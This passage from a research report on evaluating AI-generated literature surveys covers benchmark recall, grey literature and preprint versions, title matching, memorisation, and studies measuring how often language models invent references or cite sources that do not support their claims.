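Benchmarks for survey-writing systems often use these indexes or arXiv alone. All the papers in *SurveyLens* came through Semantic Scholar. *MVSS* (2026) tests its survey-writing system on 76 computer science topics and lists its arXiv-based collection as a limitation.

*SurGE* is missing about 30% of the works that its human-written surveys cite, mostly because those works were in closed-access journals or other restricted venues. Systems search a collection built from arXiv, so they cannot find the missing works there. Recall will look too high if the scoring ignores these works, and cannot exceed about 70% if it counts them. The benchmark also treats any citation to a work outside its collection as invented, even if the work is a real forum post.

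A check against published surveys can also fail to detect missing forum posts. *IdeaTaste* reports that collections built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar contained 89.1% of 2,019 relevant references from published surveys. But the surveys' reference lists came from Semantic Scholar where available, so the check could not have counted a forum post as missing if Semantic Scholar had omitted it from a survey's list.

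Suppose a question has 100 key studies, 70 in the index and 30 grey works outside it. One survey cites 63 of the indexed studies and 9 of the grey works. A second survey cites 63 of the indexed studies and 27 of the grey works. Neither cites anything else.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed studies cited | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Grey studies cited | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Recall on indexed studies | 90% | 90% |
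| Recall on grey studies | 30% | 90% |
| Recall on all 100 | 72% | 90% |
| Precision against the indexed list alone | 88% | 70% |

An evaluator whose list came from the index would report 90% recall for both surveys. The evaluator would not detect that the first survey omitted 21 grey studies, because the list omits them too. The second survey cites 18 more key studies than the first, but each would count as a false positive because it isn't on the list. This would lower the second survey's precision, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it was the worse survey.

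The overall figure alone is also a poor summary, because it depends on the mix of sources:

Overall recall = indexed share of the list × indexed recall + grey share × grey recall

For the first survey, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72. On a more theoretical question, where half of the key studies were forum posts and reports, the same two recall rates would give 60%. This drop might therefore come entirely from where researchers publish, with no change in how well the tool finds each kind of work.

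Reporting recall by source type avoids this problem. An evaluator could break down the first survey's results as follows, using invented counts for the three kinds of grey literature:

| Source type | Key studies | Cited | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed papers and preprints | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Forum posts | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Laboratory reports | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| System cards | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72% |

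Most of the missing grey works are forum posts, so searching the forum directly would probably help more than searching company websites. The counts belong in the table because, with so few works, a single one can change a percentage a lot. For example, finding one more system card would raise recall for system cards from 50% to 75%. If a category has only a handful of works, listing the missing titles is more informative than giving a percentage.

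### Which posts and reports to admit

If the benchmark list included all 2,138 Alignment Forum posts from the 2022 count, a survey of ordinary length would score badly on them, however well its writer had chosen what to cite. Posts range from careful experiments to passing thoughts, and many are early versions of later papers. Kirchner and colleagues were selective themselves, collecting more than 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison but not counting them as alignment research.

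Medical reviewers face a similar choice and generally select studies by their characteristics rather than by where they appeared. Cochrane tells reviewers to include eligible studies whatever their publication status, unless they can justify leaving them out. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, so a review of journal articles alone can make a treatment look better than it is. Reviewers assess each study's risk of bias separately, so they can include an unpublished trial without having to trust it.

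Some software engineering reviews, called multi-vocal literature reviews, combine academic papers with material written for practitioners. Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, looked for advice on the architecture of secure AI systems. They could not search the whole web, so they asked six security researchers which organisations practitioners consult, and extended the answers to a list of 20. Two of them went through everything those organisations had published, picked 42 documents that looked relevant, and checked each against the criteria they used for academic papers. They excluded all 42 because none gave guidance on system architecture. The academic search yielded three papers from 1,161 records.

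Naming the sources beforehand makes a grey literature search repeatable, but this search would have missed useful advice from any other organisation. The shared criteria also needed adjusting, because one excluded anything not published in a conference, journal or book. Taken literally, it would have ruled out all 42 documents regardless of content. An evaluator who applies the same criteria to papers and posts has to remove any that only a paper can meet.

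AI safety needs something from both fields. The medical approach is fair to unpublished work, but it relies on trials having a recognisable design, whereas an influential forum post may contain only an argument. The software engineering approach keeps the search manageable. A workable rule would admit a post, report or system card to the benchmark list if it meets four conditions:

1. It answers the survey's question and falls within the survey's dates, by the same criteria as a paper.
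2. It comes from a forum or organisation that the evaluator chose before reading the survey, or a work already on the list cites it.
3. It contributes evidence or reasoning that a reader can check, such as an experiment with its method, a proof, or an argument set out step by step.
4. The list does not already contain a paper reporting the same work. If it does, the evaluator records the post as another version of that paper.

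A system card would qualify for a survey of deception if it contained the only published test of whether a certain model deceives its users. A post that summarises someone else's experiment would fail the third condition, though it could lead the evaluator to the original. A post that points out a serious error in a well-known experiment would qualify even if few people had read the post.

The two experts then grade the admitted works the same way they grade papers. Only key works count towards key-study recall, so a survey does not lose recall for reasonably leaving out minor posts. Upvotes and citation counts can help the evaluator find candidates, but they should not decide the grade, because they favour authors the community already knows. The volunteers behind the transformative AI database said they lacked the expertise to judge which technical papers were notable, and upvotes would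 not have given them that expertise.

Experts may also disagree more about posts than about papers, especially when a post contains only an argument. The evaluator should therefore report the experts' agreement on grey literature separately and publish a list of the rejected works with the condition each one failed. Readers who would have admitted more or fewer posts can then recalculate the score.

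## Preprints that appear, change and get renamed

A benchmark list and a survey each cover the literature up to a certain date. AI safety research is growing so fast that a gap of a few months between those dates can lower recall more than a poor search does. Researchers also revise and retitle preprints after posting them, so an evaluator may not recognise a listed work in the survey's bibliography.

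### How quickly a complete survey ages

The three-conference classification described earlier found only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022 combined, then 101 from 2023, 370 from 2024, 744 from 2025 and 999 from 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Suppose a survey cites every one of these papers up to the end of a given year, and nobody updates it. Its recall falls each time the evaluator adds another year to the list:

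| Survey complete to the end of | Papers cited | Recall, list to 2024 | Recall, list to 2025 | Recall, list to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 215 | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| 2024 | 585 | 100% | 44% | 25% |
| 2025 | 1,329 | 100% | 100% | 57% |

A survey that cited every relevant paper in January 2026 would have a recall of 57% by December, even if its text didn't change. If it had cited 80% of the papers in January, its recall would fall to 46%. The real decline would be smaller, because authors often post a paper before a conference accepts it, and some of the 999 papers were already public in January.

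A human-written review can be out of date before anyone reads it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023 and posted their review in February 2025. They acknowledge that a one-off review captures the field only at the time of the search. In 2024 alone, the three conferences accepted more safety papers than in the previous five years combined. An evaluator who judged the review by its posting date would count fifteen months of research as omitted. If the evaluator used the review as the benchmark for a language model's survey from February 2025, all of the survey's newest citations would count as false positives.

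### Separating omissions from staleness

An evaluator can avoid both errors by recording two dates. The search date is the last day the survey's writer looked for papers, and it limits what a system with a search tool could have cited. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data contain little or nothing, and it limits what a model writing from memory could have cited. The evaluator scores the survey only on works that were public by the relevant date, and reports recall by the month each work first appeared.

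Suppose a system searched on 30 June 2026 and an evaluator scores its survey in December. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| First public | Works on the list | Cited | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| January to March 2026 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| April 2026 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| May 2026 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| June 2026 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| July to November 2026 | 36 | 0 | Not scored |

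Recall is 54% on the whole list (75 of 140 works) and 72% on the 104 works that the system could have found. Of the 65 missing works, 36 appeared after the search and 29 are omissions. Fifteen of the omissions appeared in the last three months before the search, so the indexes may have been slow to add new preprints. Running the survey again would deal with the 36 newer works, while searching arXiv and the forums directly might recover many of the 15. In a month with only eight works, each one changes recall by 12.5 percentage points, so an evaluator with a short list should group the months into quarters.

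A study that appeared as a forum post in March, on arXiv in May and at a conference in December should normally count as a March work, because the survey's writer could have found it then. If the study's important result first appeared in a later version, the evaluator should use that version's date, because a writer who searched in April could not have known about a result added in May.

A survey's search date can be unclear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) searched for work up to April 2025 and later reran the same queries for May 2025 to April 2026. Both searches could have missed a paper posted in April 2025 that reached the databases in May. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for work available through 1 July 2026 and then made targeted updates without repeating every query. It may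 therefore cite some later work but can't be expected to cover that period, so an evaluator should calculate its recall only up to 1 July. Automated systems could avoid the problem by saving each query with its date.

### Citation thresholds exclude new work

Some reviewers keep a search manageable by dropping papers with few citations, which mostly removes new papers. A preprint that gains two citations a month takes ten months to reach a cutoff of 20, however important it is.

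Chu's survey covers attacks on AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan and use tools, and defences against them. For work up to December 2024, it required at least 20 citations from preprints and other papers outside leading venues. It waived the threshold for later preprints because they had had too little time to collect citations. Of the 44 papers it includes from January 2025 to April 2026, only 18 had reached 20 citations. Applying the threshold to all 44 would have removed the other 26, or 59%. (A chart in the same survey shows 53 papers for those months, so the percentage is approximate.)

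The waiver applied only to recent preprints that contributed to a subject few papers covered, so a good preprint on a well-studied attack could still be excluded. Chu acknowledges that the rules favour formal venues over preprints and blog posts. If this bibliography were used as a benchmark list, it would supply popular preprints from before 2025 and preprints on neglected subjects from then on. The change of rule alone might therefore explain any change in a survey's recall at January 2025.

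A survey-writing system that ranks papers by citation count will omit new work, and a benchmark list with a citation threshold would hide the omission because it would leave out new work too. If there are too many recent papers for the experts to read, the evaluator can rank each paper by citations against others posted in the same month.

### One study under several titles

The three-conference classification included 999 papers from 2026, but full-text retrieval failed for 45 of them. All 45 were from ICML, and their titles had changed substantially between the first submission and the final version. An evaluator who matched works by title alone could miss 4.5% of the year's safety papers.

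Title changes are common across computer science. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 arXiv preprints from 2008 to 2017. Of these, 66% later came out in a journal, conference or book under the same title and 11% under a different one, so about one in seven of the published preprints had changed title. One preprint on cancer imaging had four titles in four versions, and the first and last shared little beyond the words "rectal cancer segmentation".

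Programs usually compare titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

Title similarity = 1 − changes needed / length of the longer title

A common threshold for matching titles is a similarity of 0.9. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (2016) reports that 35% of arXiv articles had more than one version. Its successor, *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018), adds "Extended Version" to the end of the title. The addition makes up 20 of the longer title's 95 characters, so the two titles have a similarity of 0.79, and a program using the 0.9 threshold would treat them as unrelated.

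Wrong titles also spread through copying. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 conference papers that cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title different from the published one. They traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. If a survey copied this reference, a title check could report it as invented even though the paper is real and relevant.

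### Matching works across versions

A safer procedure starts with the most reliable evidence and uses titles last:

1. Compare identifiers, such as DOIs, arXiv identifiers and the addresses of forum posts. Ignore the version number at the end of an arXiv identifier. If two identifiers match, check that the authors or titles roughly agree.
2. If the identifiers differ or one is missing, compare the authors and the abstract. The same first author and a closely similar abstract suggest the same study, and a person should confirm it.
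3. If there is no abstract, compare titles. Accept a close match if the authors also agree, but do not treat a poor match as proof that the works are different.
4. Have a person search for anything still unmatched, including in earlier arXiv versions and on forums.

The check in the first step matters because databases contain wrong identifiers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a safety paper on how learning systems can explore without causing harm. Some database entries for that paper lack the first author or give the wrong arXiv identifier, and hundreds of later citations repeat the wrong identifier. Identifiers can also be missing from an index. Sahu and colleagues looked up 22,935 arXiv identifiers in OpenAlex and found only 87.2% of them.

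For the second step, Lin and colleagues had planned to compare abstracts, but few records in Crossref, the DOI registry, included one. Instead, they compared first authors and used a language model to judge whether two titles had nearly the same meaning. An evaluator with a few hundred works can collect the abstracts by hand. A person still needs to make the final decision, because one research group may write several papers with similar abstracts about different experiments.

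When a study appears in several versions, such as a forum post and a conference paper, the benchmark list should merge them into one entry that gives the date of each. A survey that cites any version counts as having found the study. If the versions were listed separately, a survey that cited only the paper would appear to have omitted the post.

A failed match can count against a survey twice. Suppose a benchmark list has 100 works and a survey has 120 references. Eighty of the references are on the list, but ten of those have a different title there. Three other references are invented. If the evaluator's program compares titles only, and the database it uses to check that works exist also lacks the ten alternative titles, the results are:

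| | Correct matching | Titles only |
|---|---|---|
| Survey recall | 80% | 70% |
| Precision | 67% | 58% |
| References apparently invented | 3 (2.5%) | 13 (10.8%) |

The same ten works appear as both omissions and inventions. The second error is more damaging because it suggests that the writer made things up.

In large audits, title checks often raised false alarms. Of 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues flagged after comparing titles, 51.4% were real publications, and another 19.4% were websites, blogs and similar sources. Sakai and colleagues found at least one unmatched reference in 2,950 papers, but manual checks found an invented one in only 295 of them. False alarms could be more common for a survey of AI safety, which is likely to cite more forum posts.

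An evaluator can estimate the false alarm rate by running the same program on surveys written before language models were in common use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit based on this principle, which treats unmatched references as suspicious only where their rate exceeds the earlier baseline. If 4% of references in older surveys go unmatched, a rate of 6% in a new survey suggests that about 2% of its references need explaining.

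### Withdrawn papers and changed findings

A withdrawn paper can still pass an existence check, because arXiv keeps the earlier versions available. The score depends on when the authors withdrew it. If they withdrew it before the search date, the survey should not present the paper's results as evidence without mentioning the withdrawal, and leaving the paper out should not count as an omission. If they withdrew it later, the writer could not have known, so the evaluator should leave the score unchanged but warn readers about the withdrawal, especially if the paper was a key study.

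A later paper can also revise a finding while the earlier paper stays available. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 reproduces a paper's bibliographic details almost word for word once the paper has more than about 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, a later and longer paper by the same author, analyses the same 100 generated references and puts the threshold near 1,200. A survey that cites either paper has found the study, but any threshold it reports has to match the paper it cites.

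The difference is small here, but a revision could reverse a result that made a paper a key study. The experts should therefore grade the version that was public on the search date. If a survey reports a number from the first version when a corrected version was already available, the evaluator should record the claim as outdated rather than invented. Authors can edit forum posts without leaving a dated copy of each version, so the evaluator should save a copy of every post on the list.

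Automatic text comparison will not find all such changes. The 2016 and 2018 studies found little difference in wording between preprints and the published articles, but changing an effect from 40% to 4% alters only one character.

### Memorised bibliographies

Recall can also overstate how well a system searches, because the model may have memorized part of the bibliography behind the benchmark list during training, or learned the individual works well from other sources. Tests of screening on published reviews have the same problem. The system will probably do worse on a subject too new to be in its training data.

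*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found that the model learned titles and first authors before other details, and hardly learned publication years. A title and a first author are usually enough to match a work to a list, so even an incomplete memory can raise recall. Memory helps least with recent work. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, the share of invalid references rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025.

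There is less evidence that models remember whole bibliographies. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to list the papers that cite each of 50 publications. The model returned 53 records, none of which matched the 638 in the reference database. But lists of citing papers exist mainly in databases. A model is more likely to learn a survey's bibliography, because it is a single block of text that may appear on several websites.

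A simple test is to give the model the same question with its search tool turned off. Suppose it names 30 of the 100 listed works from memory and cites 70 when it can search, including the same 30. Searching then accounts for at least 40 of the 70 and possibly all of them, since the system might have found the other 30 by searching even if it had not remembered them. This test cannot detect whether the system found the published survey online while searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this problem for web-searching agents in general. Blocking the survey's web page prevents it but does not change what the model remembers.

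Newly posted papers, such as the June 2025 preprints that Sahu and colleagues used, offer a partial solution. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) tests systems on writing the related-work sections of recent arXiv papers and was designed to add new questions every month. But a new paper cites many old works, and those may be in a model's training data even if the new paper is not.

Reporting recall by month helps with this. In the earlier example, suppose the model's training data ended in December 2025. The model could not have remembered the 24 cited works from January to June 2026, so the system must have found them by searching. Its recall for those months is 24 out of 44, or 55%, compared with 85% for older works. Slow indexing probably explains some of the gap, but recall is still only 75% for January to March.

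A training cutoff is only a rough guide to which papers a model has seen, though. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a developer's stated cutoff does not list every document in the training data. To check its chosen cutoff, *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked each of five models about ten later papers and found no sign that the models could reliably recall them. A paper may also be older than its date suggests. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) removed papers with earlier arXiv versions from a collection meant to be new to the models, then checked a sample of 200 by hand and found an earlier public version of one (0.5%). The share could be higher in AI safety, where a paper may begin as a forum post.

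Sahu and colleagues warn that testing with new papers offers less protection as developers update their models, because the training data for a model trained on text from late 2025 may include the June preprints. The benchmark itself can also enter the training data, since *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) proposes keeping each test private until evaluators have used it, then publishing it and writing a replacement, for example every six months. An evaluator testing AI safety surveys could likewise keep the benchmark list private until the test is over, but would still need newer works for the next model.

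## Checking that cited studies exist and say what is claimed

Matching a survey's bibliography against a benchmark list shows which of the listed works it cites. An evaluator still has to find out whether the other references are real, and whether the cited works support the sentences that cite them. That takes three checks, in this order:

1. Existence: is there such a work?
2. Details: does the reference give the right title, authors, year, venue and identifier?
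3. Support: does the work back up the claim that cites it?

Nobody can compare a citation's details with those of a work that does not exist, and a person checking a claim may read the wrong paper if the citation's identifier is wrong.

### Three error rates and their denominators

Each check has its own error rate:

Invented-reference rate = invented references / all references checked

Detail-error rate = real references with at least one wrong detail / real references checked

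Unsupported-claim rate = claims that the cited source does not support / claims whose cited source is real and readable

The unsupported-claim rate is one minus the claim-support rate, provided that both exclude claims citing invented works. In the survey from the previous section, three of the 120 references are invented (2.5%). Suppose that 12 of the 117 real references contain a wrong detail (10%). Suppose also that the survey makes 300 cited claims, of which six cite invented works, and that 44 of the other 294 lack support (15%). An evaluator who counted the six claims as unsupported would report an unsupported-claim rate of 17% instead of 15%.

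Published studies often divide by something else, such as links or whole papers. A rate per paper rises with the length of the bibliography. If each reference has a probability p of being invented, independently of the others, a paper with n references contains at least one invented reference with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reference independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a paper with 20 references has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented reference, and a survey with 120 has a 70% chance. In practice, some papers contain many invented references, which lowers the share of papers affected. The share of papers affected can still be much higher than the share of references. In their audit of conference papers, Xu and colleagues confirmed that 739 of the 2.2 million references they checked were invalid (0.03%), but 1.07% of the papers contained at least one.

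Invention rates also depend on whether refusals are counted. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest invention rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the answers it did give, 21.3% were inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%, so it looks less reliable than Opus 4.8 if refusals are counted and more reliable if they are excluded.

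The evaluator also needs a rule for separating invented references from real ones with wrong details. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint Guillaume Cabanac had posted in 2021. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, which never published the work, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A workable rule is to count a reference as real if its title, authors and identifier, taken together, point to one work that the writer could plausibly have meant. The evaluator should report borderline cases, such as the Cabanac citation, on a separate line in the results.

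Some references exist only as citations in other papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the audit of 111 million references, accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. Several papers by the same group of researchers cite one such reference, on detecting tampered hardware. Xu and colleagues searched the cited journal's archive, found no such paper and counted the reference as untraceable, though the larger audit could accept it.

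### How often models invent references

Early tests asked a chatbot for references and counted how many existed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the share of invented references ranged from 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments from 2023 to 2025. The lowest figure comes from a test of 176 citations generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced.

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for blocks of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. The share of references without a matching title ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. Rates also varied greatly by subject, and DeepSeek's was 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in computer science's catch-all category. They present these rates as a controlled baseline, since people usually ask for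 references while drafting a particular argument.

The biomedical test came closer to that situation. Each of 26 models read passages from published papers with one reference removed and had to supply it. The share of supplied references that were invented ranged from 10% to 98%, and averaged 35% among the five models released in 2026. But the test made invention more likely, because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself invented, so the models were asked for a work that had never existed.

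A model does better when it can choose what to cite. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without access to search. They could verify 78% of the references it gave at a low reasoning setting and 85% at a high setting. Of the remaining references at the high setting, they found a possible match for 8% of the total and no acceptable match for 7%. They warn that a work may exist even if they failed to match it, so the invented share at the high setting could be up to 15%.

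Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links instead of references. They tried to open every link in the reports that ten models with search tools had written on 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links failed. They then looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and took an archived copy as evidence that a link had once been real. They counted failed links with no archived copy as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links.

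They call those rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visitors. But a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented, which raises the rates. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit of nearly 2.5 million published biomedical papers. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that did not exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

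*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* explains that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million. They looked for identifiers that did not match the rest of the reference and for titles that no major database contained. Their audit therefore could not detect invented references without an identifier.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* started from titles, so it did cover such references. It estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 by counting unmatched titles beyond the rate that was normal before language models. The data end in August 2025, and the estimate assumes that the trend continued to December. The method cannot identify the individual invented references, because it does not distinguish them from ordinary errors.

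Both audits cover PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, but their results differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in papers published over more than three years. The title-based audit estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone, scaling up from a 10% sample.

| Source | What counted as a failure | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Title without a match | References from 13 models, on request | 14% to 95% |
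| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | Title without a match | Responses from 26 models asked for a missing reference | 10% to 98% |
| Mobini and colleagues | No acceptable match | References from GPT-5.5 at high effort | 7% |
| Rao and colleagues | Dead link with no archived copy | Links from ten models with search | 3% to 13% |
| Topaz and colleagues | At least one invented reference | Biomedical papers from early 2026 | 0.36% |
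| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | References in four archives, August 2025 | 0.2% to 1.9% |

Ranking these results would be a mistake, because the first four rows describe models working without a human editor, while the last two describe papers whose authors had a chance to delete references they could not find. The two audits of published work also use different denominators. The tests of models are the closer comparison for a survey that nobody edited, but only if the system that wrote it had the same access to search as the models tested.

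### Real works with wrong details

In the biomedical test, 7,581 answers named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97% of these and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in only 52%. The models usually got the first author right and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers in 78% and 77% of their answers, so checking only that the papers existed would have shown almost no difference between them. But Opus listed the authors correctly in 79% of those answers, and Sonnet in only 29%.

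About 52% of the 7,581 references had at least one wrong detail. Of all 24,518 responses, 85% failed to give a fully correct reference, but that figure also includes invented references, refusals and papers without a matching identifier. Either percentage could be reported as the error rate.

AI tools that can search still get reference details wrong. Hell and colleagues, whose physics test compared AI suggestions with researchers' own lists, found at least one wrong detail in 64% of 641 references from three such tools in mid-2025. The rate was 22% for ChatGPT Deep Research and about 75% for each of the other two. The first author was the detail most often wrong, the reverse of the biomedical pattern, so an evaluator needs to check every field.

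The evaluator should count errors that lead a reader to the wrong work, or to none, separately from harmless ones. A wrong year may only mean that the writer cited the preprint instead of the journal version. A wrong identifier is more serious because it takes the reader to a different work. In the biomedical test, for example, one model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

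### Whether the source supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with linked citations. A program split each report into pairs of a claim and a source cited for it, then fetched the sources. A language model judged whether each source was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

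For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were on topic. Sources supported the claims less often, from 39% of claim-source pairs for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who followed a link would usually find a relevant page and might assume it supported the claim. *DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit of AI search engines and deep research tools, reported citation accuracy in a similar range, from 40% to 80%.

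Support fell as the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches or page visits, that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The figures for two calls probably rest on few claims, since a model can read very little in two calls. The later decline still matters for surveys, because they need many sources. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model that has to combine more material is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source. If so, a system that improves its survey recall by reading more papers may also describe them less accurately, and an evaluator who measured only recall or only accuracy would miss the trade-off.

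Human authors also misdescribe their sources. Baethge and Jergas, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), pooled 46 studies in which people checked about 32,000 statements in medical articles against the works they cited. About 17% of the statements were inaccurate, and 8% were seriously so. Accuracy had not improved in recent years.

By that standard, the best model in the test by Onweller and colleagues, with 23% of pairs unsupported, was not far behind human authors, and most of the others were well behind. But the scoring rules were harsh. The judge failed a pair if it was uncertain, and the program treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. A human author who puts one reference at the end of a paragraph often means it to cover only the last sentence. A fair comparison would apply the same rules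 to surveys written by people, and AI safety has no published quotation-error rate to use instead.

The choice between counting claims and counting claim-citation pairs can matter more than the judge's strictness. If a survey makes 100 claims, each with three citations of which only one supports the claim, its support rate is 100% by claim and 33% by pair. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a measure that divides by the number of citations. It also reports the average number of supported citations per task, which helps identify reports that score well only because they cite very little.

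A claim can match its source and still be wrong. The Retraction Watch article gives the number of invented references in the biomedical audit as 4,406, whereas *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* gives 4,046, probably because two digits were swapped. A survey that cited Retraction Watch for the larger number would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability. An evaluator can cover part of that chain by tracing every important number to the study that produced it.

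Reading the sources takes time, so most evaluators will have to check a sample. If 80% of 100 randomly chosen claim-citation pairs pass, the true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. The evaluator should also check every citation behind the survey's main conclusions, because those claims matter more, and report the results separately. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the biomedical audit for treating references that a paper's conclusions depend on the same as incidental ones.

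For each claim and the study it cites, the evaluator should record the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. A simple yes or no would miss partial support. For example, a survey might write that a method detects deception when the paper tested it on only one small model. The evaluator should also record "could not tell" separately from "unsupported", especially for works behind a paywall.

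### Whether search tools have ended invented references

Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, argues that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent references, and that the remaining problem is real papers cited for claims they do not support. Tay attributes the rarity of invented references to how these tools are built. The tool retrieves records from an index and labels each one, and the language model cites them by label in its answer. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record and fills in the reference from the index, so the model never has to write a title or an author's name.

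Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind through an automatic checker. It matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven turned out to be real. With no invented references in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below the rates for models writing from memory. Hell and colleagues also found no invented references among 139 from ChatGPT Deep Research, or among 40 from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026. The newer result comes from a single project, and the true rate could be as high as 7%.

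Other tests of models with search were less reassuring. In the same physics study, Gemini could search the web but still invented 21 of 306 references (7%). In the study by Rao and colleagues, Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of invented links, at 13%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Xu and colleagues found that turning on search had no consistent effect across the 13 models they tested.

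These results could be explained by whether the system copies its references from what it retrieved. A model that can search may still write a reference or a link from memory. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend the addresses of several pages into one that looks right, and that OpenAI's agent may be limited to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect these systems. When they gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%.

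Tay's view is therefore well supported for tools that fill in references from an index, but too strong for general chatbots with search, at least those of 2025. The best of the newer general systems may now do as well as the index-based tools, but the published tests of them are small. Tools that cite only from an index cannot cite a forum post that the index lacks, which is a drawback for AI safety. A general agent can cite the post, but its design may not prevent it from inventing one.

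Neither design ensures that a cited paper supports the claim attached to it. The code that checks labels confirms that the tool retrieved a paper, but it cannot detect whether the model overstated the paper's findings or gave a fact the label of a different retrieved paper. In surveys written with search, misdescribed studies are probably a larger problem than invented ones. In the tests described here, current tools invent at most a few percent of references, while a quarter or more of claims lack support in the source cited.

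### Errors in automatic checkers

An automatic checker extracts the references from a document, looks each one up in scholarly databases and flags those without a good match. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports a test of five free tools on 104 references from three documents. People had checked every reference by hand and found that 71 were real and 33 were problematic. The problematic ones included invented references and references with wrong details.

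| Tool | Real references flagged | Problematic references missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 34 of 71 (48%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 of 71 (28%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 53 of 71 (75%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 31% |
| RefChecker | 36 of 71 (51%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 47% |

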